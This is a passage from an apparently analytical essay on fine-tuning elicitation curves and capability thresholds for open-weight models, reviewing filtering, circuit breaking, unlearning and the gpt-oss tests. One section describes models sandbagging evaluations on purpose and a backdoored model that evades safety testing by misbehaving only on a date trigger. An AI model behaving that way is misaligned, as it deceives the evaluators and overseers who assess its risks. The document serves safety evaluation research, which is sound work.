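O'Brien and colleagues ran a large experiment in which the order of the curves matters for policy. They compared two ways of keeping a model from answering questions about hazardous biology. One was filtering the pre-training data so that the model never read most of the relevant documents. The other was circuit breaking, used here to disrupt a finished model's internal activity when the subject came up.

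They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. Their strong filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of about 6,000, or 8% to 9% of the documents. Their weak filter did the same for most of the training, but in the final stage it restored documents that a classifier had classified as harmless.

| Score before fine-tuning | Cleaned multiple-choice test | Test scoring each answer separately |
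|---|---|---|
| No filter | 43% | 36% |
| Strong filter | 35% | 24% |
| Weak filter | 34% | 27% |

Random guessing would score 25% on either test. Lower scores are better here, and circuit breaking produced a lower score than filtering on the multiple-choice test but a higher one on the other test.

Fine-tuning on biology papers for 10,000 steps (305 million tokens) improved all the models. O'Brien and colleagues write that the circuit-broken model returned to the level of the unfiltered one "after only a minor amount of tampering". The filtered models were still noticeably below that level at the end. On the multiple-choice test, the circuit-broken model started below the filtered ones and finished above them, so the curves must cross, apparently early in the run.

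On the multiple-choice test, circuit breaking does better at the left end of the curve, which is the part that matters for a developer who keeps the weights private and allows no fine-tuning. Filtering does better along nearly all of the rest, which matters if the developer publishes the weights. On the other test, the filtered models scored lower both before and after fine-tuning, so that comparison may not need a weighting. Whether two curves cross can therefore depend on the test format.

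Filtering might have lowered the scores just by removing practice with multiple-choice questions. To check, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model and a weakly filtered one on nearly 99,000 such questions, leaving out any that their list of terms flagged. The unfiltered model's score rose from 43.6% to 45.6%, and the filtered model's from 33.9% to 35.8%. The gap hardly changed, which suggests that the filtered model did know less.

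The curves look different again when the training text is unrelated to biology. When O'Brien and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles, the circuit-broken model soon recovered its score, while the filtered models did not improve. We would expect this if circuit breaking hides knowledge and filtering prevents the model from acquiring it. Someone without any biology papers could therefore undo circuit breaking but not filtering.

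The ranking can also change without fine-tuning. When the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models did almost as well as the unfiltered one, and the circuit-broken models did badly. No safeguard withstood fine-tuning combined with a helpful passage. Filtered models with circuit breaking resisted a wider range of attacks than models with only one of the two safeguards.

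These models are fairly weak by current standards, and a better attack might elicit more capability from them, as O'Brien and colleagues point out. They describe filtering as a way to resist fine-tuning, but don't expect it to withstand an unlimited amount of good data.

### The same answers but a different curve

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, question what the number of steps in such an experiment measures. They took the unfiltered model and the strongly filtered one from O'Brien and colleagues' study and changed their weights without changing the output for any input. This change is quick and needs no training or data.

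Many different settings of a network's weights produce identical outputs, but a model can learn faster from one setting than from another because training adjusts the weights. Rosati and colleagues altered the unfiltered model to learn more slowly and the filtered one to learn faster. They then fine-tuned all four versions on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and measured accuracy every 25 steps. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the spread over three runs.

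| Model | Steps to reach 60% on the training questions | Final accuracy, training questions | Final accuracy, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 100, 125, 125 | 68.9 ± 1.8 | 60.0 ± 2.2 |
| Unfiltered, slowed | 225, 225, 250 | 61.5 ± 7.6 | 42.7 ± 5.4 |
| Filtered, as released | 150, 150, 175 | 58.5 ± 5.0 | 45.3 ± 4.1 |
| Filtered, sped up | 125, 125, 150 | 69.3 ± 4.4 | 54.0 ± 5.0 |

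As released, the unfiltered model reached 60% first, with a median of 125 steps against 150 for the filtered model. After it was slowed, its median rose to 225, so the ranking reversed even though slowing it had not changed its knowledge or its answers. Three runs are few, but every slowed run took longer than every run of the filtered model, so the reversal is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the runs differed only in the order of the training questions.

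The evidence about new questions is weaker. With only 100 held-out questions, a score near 45% has a standard error of about 5 points, so the slowed model's 42.7% can't be distinguished from the filtered model's 45.3%. The researchers also used the full test, on which always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so neither model had clearly learned more than that shortcut. The unfiltered model's drop from 60.0% to 42.7% is much larger and harder to attribute to sampling error.

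The experiment was also much shorter than the original and used different data. It made a single pass over about 1,170 test questions, in 293 steps of four questions each. O'Brien and colleagues trained on scientific papers for up to 10,000 steps of 16 texts each. A short run can show that the speed of early learning is easy to change, but not whether the filtered models would have caught up with more training.

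Rosati and colleagues write in their introduction that filtering may have little or no effect on resistance to fine-tuning once one accounts for such alterations. Their results don't fully support this. The sped-up filtered model still ended 6 points below the unfiltered one on held-out questions, although that gap could be noise. More importantly, they didn't try to speed up the unfiltered model. An attacker would want the fastest version of either model, so a fair comparison needs the fastest version of each. In their discussion, they make the more modest claim that removing information doesn't by itself guarantee slow relearning, and say that filtering can still be useful.

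It is also unclear how much of the effect would remain with better tuning. All four versions used the simplest training algorithm at one learning rate. In another of the paper's experiments, on a small classifier, a suitable learning rate eliminated a similar slowdown. In a third, on a very small language model, an alteration that preserved the outputs cut relearning from 280 steps to 25, even with each version at the best of three learning rates. But both versions did best at the highest rate tried, so a wider search might have changed the result, and there was only one run of each.

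The number of fine-tuning steps a model needs to reach a score depends on both its weights and the training procedure. It can't be deduced from the model's knowledge or its answers to questions. Two models that give identical answers can have different elicitation curves, and a developer could make a model look resistant to elicitation without removing anything from it.

Crossing points measured in steps are just as easy to move. If the budgets for A and B were steps, and B had been slowed by a factor of 1.8, like the unfiltered model, the crossing would move from 345 steps to about 630. Tuning both models thoroughly at every budget reduces this problem, though there may still be a faster way to reach a given score. Rosati and colleagues didn't test circuit breaking, so their results don't show whether its crossing with filtering would move.

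### Models that start at different scores

A small amount of fine-tuning can widen the gap between two models as well as close it. In 2025, *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reported the effect of fine-tuning three sizes of the open model Qwen2.5-Instruct on 29 written-out solutions from DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length. The 32-billion-weight version became substantially better at reasoning, while the 1.5- and 7-billion-weight versions improved slightly or got worse.

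The larger model also improved substantially when training could change only an adapter with 0.03% as many trainable weights. This makes it more likely that the model already had much of the ability, and less likely that it gained more just because it had more weights to adjust. But the result covers only one small budget, and doesn't show what the smaller models could do with thousands of solutions.

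The smaller models' validation loss did improve, which means they became better at predicting the text of the solutions, but they didn't become better at solving problems. Two models could therefore have similar loss curves but very different curves for correct answers. An evaluator who wants to compare abilities should plot correct answers.

Comparing how much each model gains can mislead when the models start at different scores, as results in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* show. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether an addition to an existing unlearning method made it harder to reverse. They removed knowledge about hacking or hazardous biology from a Llama model, fine-tuned it on 80% of that material, and tested it on the other 20%. In their main comparison on hacking, the model rose from 20.2% to 37.2% with the existing method and from 25.9% to 31.6% with the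 addition.

The gains are 17.0 and 5.7 points, a difference of 11.3. But half of that difference arises because the second model started 5.7 points higher. The final scores differ by only 5.6 points.

To remove this ambiguity, Xiao and colleagues saved copies of the model throughout unlearning with each method and fine-tuned every copy. They then compared copies that had nearly the same score before fine-tuning.

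| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking, existing method | 23.6% | 38.9% |
| Hacking, with the addition | 23.9% | 32.6% |
| Biology, existing method | 23.2% | 29.6% |
| Biology, with the addition | 22.8% | 25.4% |

The addition still helped, and the starting scores can no longer explain the difference. The copies also predicted ordinary text about equally well, so the addition had not simply done more damage to the model. However, the full sets contained only 203 questions on hacking and 144 on biology, so the held-out fifths had about 41 and 29. Xiao and colleagues reduced the noise by averaging the probability of the correct answer instead of counting right and wrong answers, but differences of 4 to 6 points on so few questions are still weak evidence.

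Researchers can also match models on other properties. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) tests an unlearning method that deletes selected weights. It compares this method with others when the resulting models perform equally well on material they were meant to keep, and with a rival method that deletes the same share of weights or changes the weights by nearly the same total amount. The first method kept its advantage in each comparison, so differences in these properties cannot fully explain it.

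Matching is less reliable when the test is small. A copy picked for scoring 23% on 40 questions may well have a true score several points higher or lower. As with training settings, it is safer to choose the copies with one set of questions and compare them on another.

Unlearning suits this approach because the researcher can choose the starting score by deciding when to stop. An evaluator comparing finished models from two developers usually can't do this, so it is safer to compare the scores the models reach at each budget and report the starting scores next to them. A and B both start at 0.20, so comparing their gains gives the same answer as comparing their scores.

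## Setting a capability threshold on the curve

Comparing two models doesn't show whether either one is capable enough to need stronger safeguards. For that, a developer or regulator needs a threshold. On an elicitation curve, a threshold is a pair made up of a score $s^*$ and a budget $b^*$, and a model counts as over it if

$$f(b^*) \ge s^*.$$

In other words, the model is over the threshold if someone with a budget of $b^*$ could get it to score at least $s^*$.

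### How the verdict depends on the budget

We can also state the rule using $T(s^*)$, the smallest budget that reaches the score $s^*$. The model is over the threshold if $T(s^*) \le b^*$. The two versions are equivalent. If $f(b^*) \ge s^*$, then $b^*$ reaches the score, so the smallest budget that does can't be larger than $b^*$. Conversely, if $T(s^*) \le b^*$, the curve is still at least $s^*$ at $b^*$, because a best-so-far curve never falls.

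Suppose the threshold is a score of 0.50 with 100 examples. By interpolation on a logarithmic axis, model A scores about 0.54 with 100 examples and model B about 0.38, so only A is above the threshold. If the threshold is instead 0.60 with 1,000 examples, only B is above it, with a score of about 0.68 to A's 0.56. The table shows which models are above the threshold at each budget up to 2,048 examples.

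| Budget $b^*$ (examples) | Over a score of 0.50 | Over a score of 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 21 | Neither | Neither |
| 22 to 239 | A | Neither |
| 240 to 450 | A and B | Neither |
| 451 to 2,048 | A and B | B |

A policy that sets a threshold score but not the number of fine-tuning examples therefore doesn't determine which models are over the threshold. If the threshold is 0.50, an evaluator could truthfully report that neither model is over it after fine-tuning on 10 examples, that only A is after 100, or that both are after 1,000.

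### Choosing the score

Ideally, $s^*$ is the score at which a model could contribute to a particular harm. This score is hard to establish because most tests of dangerous abilities use harmless substitutes for the real task. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b before publishing its weights. The tests measured hacking ability partly with competition puzzles. Wallace and colleagues consider a low score strong evidence that a model lacks skills it would need for a real attack, but they don't think a high score proves that it could carry one out. A model that exceeds a threshold based on a substitute test therefore isn't necessarily dangerous, though it may need safeguards or more realistic tests.

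Human experts' scores can help set $s^*$, but they vary widely between tests. In the OpenAI study, the expert baseline was 80% on multiple-choice questions about practical biological know-how, 54% on finding errors in laboratory protocols, and about 20% on long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. A threshold of 0.50 would be far below expert level on the first test and far above it on the last.

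Evaluators can also take $s^*$ from an already assessed reference model. Wallace and colleagues used o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" capability level in biology and hacking. If another model scores below o3 on all the relevant tests after heavy fine-tuning, it is probably below that level too. This conclusion covers only capability. OpenAI could monitor the use of o3 and withdraw it, but it can't do that with a model whose weights are public.

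A threshold set relative to a reference model can also drift upward. If each release may score 0.02 higher than the last, ten releases can raise the accepted score by 0.20. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open releases could reach a dangerous level this way without any clear jump, so developers should consider absolute risk as well as the risk each release adds. At least one threshold should therefore be a fixed score.

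### Choosing the budget

The fine-tuning budget should reflect what particular groups of people could do. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four groups who could realistically exploit a model with public weights. Ordinary users don't change the weights and rely on ready-made tricks. Skilled developers have one machine and public fine-tuning tools. Professional teams can fine-tune the whole model and build agents around it. Well-resourced actors have money, data and computing power comparable to those of a model developer.

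The descriptions don't include numbers of examples, steps or dollars, so the budgets and scores in the next table are invented. The required score rises with the group's resources, on the assumption that experts gain little from a model that knows less than they do.

| Group | Budget (examples) | Score needed | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | 0 | 0.50 | 0.20, under | 0.20, under |
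| Skilled developers | 32 | 0.50 | 0.52, over | 0.27, under |
| Professional teams | 512 | 0.60 | 0.56, under | 0.62, over |
| Well-resourced actors | 2,048 | 0.65 | 0.56, under | 0.74, over |

One capable group is enough to cause harm, so a model that crosses the threshold for any group should count as over it. Models A and B both cross it, for different reasons.

The groups also affect each other because, as Tse and colleagues point out, a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. An ordinary user's effective budget is then the largest budget of anyone willing to share. If someone with 2,048 examples shares the fine-tuned weights, ordinary users get a score of 0.56 from A and 0.74 from B, both above the 0.50 they need.

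Tse and colleagues suggest that capability thresholds may need to be lower for models with public weights than for those kept on a company's servers. A lower threshold for the score before fine-tuning would not distinguish A from B, because both start at 0.20. It seems better to keep $s^*$ the same and use a larger $b^*$ for public weights. This also fits their advice to assess what a well-resourced person could extract by fine-tuning.

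Realistic budgets differ by a factor of at least ten thousand. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with a strong technical team and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, though not enough to build a comparable model from scratch. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The largest models cost more to fine-tune, but for many open models the number of steps will hardly limit anyone. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether getting suitable training data is a serious obstacle. If it is, $b^*$ should be measured in training examples; otherwise, the evaluator should probably set $b^*$ where the curve levels off.

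### Allowing for error and for better methods

An evaluator who simply compares the measured score with $s^*$ will clear a model whose true score is exactly $s^*$ about half the time. A more cautious rule uses the upper confidence limit of the curve. The model counts as over the threshold if

$$\hat f(b^*) + 1.64\,\text{SE} \ge s^*,$$

where $\hat f(b^*)$ is the measured score and SE is its standard error. This rule clears such a model only about 5% of the time.

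For example, suppose B's three runs with 128 examples score 0.36, 0.40 and 0.44. The average has a standard error of 0.023 from the differences between runs and about 0.015 from the choice of 1,000 test questions, or 0.028 combined. The upper limit is 0.40 + 1.64 × 0.028, or about 0.45. Three runs are too few to estimate the spread well, and a stricter calculation that allows for this gives an upper limit of 0.48. Both limits are below a threshold of 0.50. If the threshold were 0.47, the result would depend on the calculation, so the evaluator should choose one in advance. An attacker can also repeat the training and keep the best run, so the average may understate the capability an attacker could obtain.

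This rule gives developers a reason to measure carefully. Suppose a model's true score is 0.45 and the threshold is 0.50. With a standard error of 0.028, the evaluator would wrongly put the model over the threshold about 44% of the time. Halving the standard error would reduce that to about 3%.

The confidence limit doesn't allow for better elicitation methods in the future, so the threshold also needs a margin. The evaluator can multiply the budget by a factor $k$, add a margin $m$ to the score, or do both:

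$$\hat f(k\,b^*) + 1.64\,\text{SE} + m \ge s^*.$$

A larger budget accounts for methods that get more out of each example, while a score margin accounts for methods that raise the final level, such as better tools or demonstrations. If we ignore measurement error, B stays under a threshold of 0.50 with 100 examples when the evaluator doubles the budget, but goes over it when they quadruple the budget. A is under a threshold of 0.60 with 1,000 examples, and doubling the budget makes no difference because A's curve is flat, but a score margin of 0.05 would put it over.

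There is no good method for deciding how large the margin should be. The AI Security Institute cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute would have. This suggests that the margin may need to be large, though the range doesn't translate directly into a number of fine-tuning examples or points on a test.

Anthropic's original policy, from 2023, called for a sixfold buffer below the threshold and for using 1% of compute on elicitation. If that means 1% of pre-training compute, it is a generous amount. O'Brien and colleagues pre-trained their models on 550 billion tokens, so 1% would have covered fine-tuning on 5.5 billion, about 18 times as many as they used in their 10,000-step runs. Anthropic dropped both numbers in 2024. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), specific methods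 can become outdated, and the science was not mature enough to determine exactly how large the buffer should be.

A developer that retests regularly needs a smaller margin, because the margin only has to last until the next test. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* recommends repeating evaluations as fine-tuning methods and agent tools improve, which works as long as the developer keeps the weights secure. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods was enough to require a new full assessment. Anthropic counted calendar months because it had no better measure of progress. Once a developer publishes the weights, it can't take them back, so the margin has to cover whatever methods people invent while the model is still useful to them.

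### A single pair, a boundary line or an average

A threshold set as a single pair, a score and a number of examples, is the easiest to explain and test, but it ignores the rest of the curve. For example, B would fall below a threshold of 0.60 at 400 examples, although it passes 0.60 with about 50 more.

A boundary line gives a score $s^*(b)$ for every budget, and a model is over the line if its curve touches or crosses it anywhere. The line is useful only if it rises. Because a model's curve never falls, a model that is over a flat or falling line at some budget is also over it at the largest one, so a single pair at the largest budget would give the same result. A rising line reflects the idea that a score must be higher to be worrying when fewer people have the budget to achieve it.

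Suppose the line starts at 0.50 with 32 examples and rises by 0.05 each time the budget quadruples, reaching 0.65 at 2,048. A is over the line at 32 examples, and B is over it at 512. A model has to stay under the line at every budget tested, so testing more budgets doesn't make it easier for a dangerous model to pass, but it does increase the chance that noise will put a harmless model over. Justifying the height of the line at every budget is a greater difficulty, because even one score is hard to tie to a harm.

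A weighted area averages the scores, with each budget weighted by how likely people are to have it. If the weights for 8, 32, 128, 512 and 2,048 examples are 10%, 20%, 30%, 25% and 15%, the average is 0.54 for A and 0.46 for B. This uses the whole curve and suits comparisons between models. But it is seriously flawed as a safety threshold, because low scores at small budgets can offset a dangerous score at a large one, even though they don't reduce the harm a well-equipped group could cause. A threshold of 0.50 would clear B, although anyone with 2,048 examples could get a score of 0.74 from it.

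Setting two or three pairs, each tied to a different group of people, seems the best compromise. It gives most of the benefit of a boundary line and requires far fewer judgements about harm.

### Misuse by people and the model's own behaviour

This kind of threshold concerns what people could get a model to do. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, calls tests for this purpose "human-bounding". A test team stands in for the people who might misuse the model. If the team has at least as much skill, labour and equipment as they do, its best result should be at least as good as theirs. Redwood gives the example of a team of 100 full-time contractors, which would probably outnumber and outperform lone terrorists. But no team could match everything the whole machine-learning research community might eventually do with a published model.

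An elicitation curve suits this purpose well. $f(b^*)$ is generally only a lower bound on what people could achieve, but it is a reasonable upper bound for a particular group if the evaluator's procedure is at least as good as that group's. People can check this by comparing the evaluator's skills, data and computing power with the group's.

Redwood Research uses "generalization-bounding" for tests of a different danger, that a model does badly when tested but well in real use because something there brings out the ability. The model might, for instance, be underperforming on purpose. Nobody has to fine-tune it for this to happen, so there is no attacker whose resources could determine $b^*$. The evaluator needs to know that fine-tuning would have revealed the ability if the model had it, and Redwood Research gives several reasons why it might not:

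- The model may underperform only on tasks that the training leaves out. If an evaluator splits ten dangerous tasks at random into five for training and five for testing, the model might hide its ability on just one of the test tasks.
- Human demonstrations may be worse than the model's own best strategy. AI agents in one set of research tasks checked their scores about eight times as often as the human participants did, so training them to work like people could make them worse.
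- If the model underperforms only rarely, correcting this lowers the training loss very little, so training may not remove the behaviour.
- A model may be able to tell its own writing from a demonstrator's. It could then predict the demonstrations well during training and still do badly when it writes its own answers.

A large rise in the score after a few examples, as with A, is therefore much stronger evidence that a model already has a dangerous ability than a flat curve is that it lacks one. After such a rise, the developer should allow for the possibility that the model will use the ability without any fine-tuning. Researchers can use password-locked models to test whether a procedure recovers hidden abilities, but only abilities they have already observed.

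Choosing a very large $b^*$ doesn't solve the problem, because the training itself may teach the model the ability. Redwood Research gives the example of a model that evades safety testing by misbehaving only when it sees the date 2024. Even GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, could probably learn to do this, so success after training would be little evidence that the original model had the ability.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

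In the gpt-oss study, a developer applied something close to this rule. Wallace and colleagues first used reinforcement learning to stop the model from refusing dangerous requests. They then trained one version on biology with a web browser, and another on 264 hacking challenges with a command line and a browser. The budget $b^*$ was that of the attacker with a million dollars or more, and o3's score on each test served roughly as $s^*$.

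On OpenAI's own biology tests, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on practical know-how and scored lower on the other tests. On four outside tests, it did about as well as o3 on average. On the hacking tests, fine-tuning produced at most a small improvement, and the model never beat o3. In simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless the researchers gave it hints.

If matching o3 on any single test counted as crossing the threshold, gpt-oss would have crossed it because of that one point. OpenAI considered the results as a whole, and since o3 was itself below "High", narrowly beating it on one test didn't mean reaching that level. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached "High" in either field. The company then published the weights.

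The study plots biology scores against training steps. On the test with long written answers, the score rose from near zero, when the model refused most questions, to above the expert baseline. The rise came partly from the model no longer refusing and partly from greater ability. The comparison with o3 used the final scores, not the shape of the curve.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have fallen short of the model's maximum capability. Their training sets were fairly small and contained no real, previously unknown software flaws, and their agent tools were simple. They also didn't restore the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the pre-training data. Evaluators with the same million-dollar computing budget as an attacker may still lack the attacker's data or ideas.

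The budget for a test like this should state how many attempts the model gets as well as how much training. The researchers estimated from a fitted curve that gpt-oss would need 367 tries at each of the hardest hacking challenges to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably couldn't.

### Published policies in late 2026

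Anthropic's current policy, which took effect in July 2026, describes its thresholds in words and doesn't set a fine-tuning budget, test score or curve for any of them. One threshold covers AI systems that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. The policy does describe the kind of team it considers for the design of new weapons, for example one with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from leading programmes. An evaluator could use that description to estimate $b^*$.

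The 2025 version contained more about elicitation. Researchers had to show that they couldn't get sufficiently useful results from the model, even with enough resources to extrapolate to realistic attackers. They had to assume that someone might steal the weights, and to consider what the thief could gain by fine-tuning. At a minimum, they had to do basic fine-tuning to make the model follow instructions, use tools and refuse less. Anthropic also allowed some headroom for improvements in the months after testing but didn't say how much.

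OpenAI's 2025 definition of "High" capability in biology, which Wallace and colleagues quote, is also qualitative. A model meets it if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get otherwise. The definition doesn't specify a score or budget, so the researchers had to choose their own attacker and reference model.

Tse and colleagues published their framework in November 2026 on behalf of Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, which develops the GLM models. They consider worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning necessary before an open release. They recommend basing the threshold on an overall judgement that weighs the model's abilities, the people who might misuse it and the setting against society's ability to cope.

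They also describe how Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then more people got access through the company's servers, and Z.AI published the weights only after the safety evaluations were complete. A staged release lets the developer raise $b^*$ gradually, because outsiders can't freely fine-tune the model until the last stage.

Few developers have reported tests of this kind. In August 2026, Casper and colleagues wrote that gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model they knew of whose developer had published adversarial fine-tuning tests done before release. They had checked the documentation of ten widely downloaded language models from 2025, including Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma 3, and found such tests only for gpt-oss. The survey only covers models released by October 2025, and some developers may have run tests without publishing them.

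### Objections

Fine-tuning tests can be expensive, and trying every possible attack is impractical. Even OpenAI didn't have the capacity to fine-tune the rival models it compared with gpt-oss. But testing against a threshold takes much less work than measuring a full curve. In the small plan for models A and B, testing one budget takes nine runs per model, or about three hours. The evaluator can also stop as soon as the model clearly reaches $s^*$ at any budget up to $b^*$, because more training can't change that result. Showing that a model stays below the threshold takes more work, but developers who want to publish a model's weights can reasonably pay for it.

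A more troubling objection is that the test requires creating dangerous material. A good training set for a harmful task may itself be hazardous, and so may the model trained on it. OpenAI kept the weights of its fine-tuned models private and described its methods only in general terms. Much of its training data was fairly harmless. For example, OpenAI had o3 insert errors into laboratory protocols from the internet, then trained gpt-oss to find them. Harmless substitutes make the test safer but less complete, since an attacker would train on the real task. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check the result. A developer could publish the budgets and scores and let a trusted outside group inspect the data.

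Anthropic's experience with its 1% rule and sixfold buffer supports the criticism that exact numbers give a false sense of precision. Leaving out the budget doesn't solve this, because every test uses some amount of fine-tuning, even if that amount is zero. The evaluator can instead report the range of budgets over which the verdict stays the same. A scores above 0.50 at every budget from 22 examples upwards, so its verdict is the same whether $b^*$ is 100 or 1,000. B's verdict changes at about 240 examples, so people who disagree about which of those budgets to use have to settle that before they can judge B.

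Developers could also game the budget. A developer who had seen B's curve could propose a threshold of 0.50 with 200 examples, which sounds reasonable but was chosen so that B would pass. Another could train a model to resist fine-tuning just long enough to pass, or alter its weights so that it learns more slowly without losing any knowledge. Casper and colleagues warn that the lack of common tests could encourage superficial safeguards of this kind.

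To prevent this, someone other than the developer should fix the fine-tuning budget $b^*$ before the tests begin. Outside testers should also try several training methods and continue fine-tuning to at least four times $b^*$. If the score jumps soon after $b^*$, the safeguard is probably superficial, and the model should count as over the threshold. Setting the budget in dollars or hours of expert work would also help, because a safeguard that only slows learning adds many training steps but little cost.
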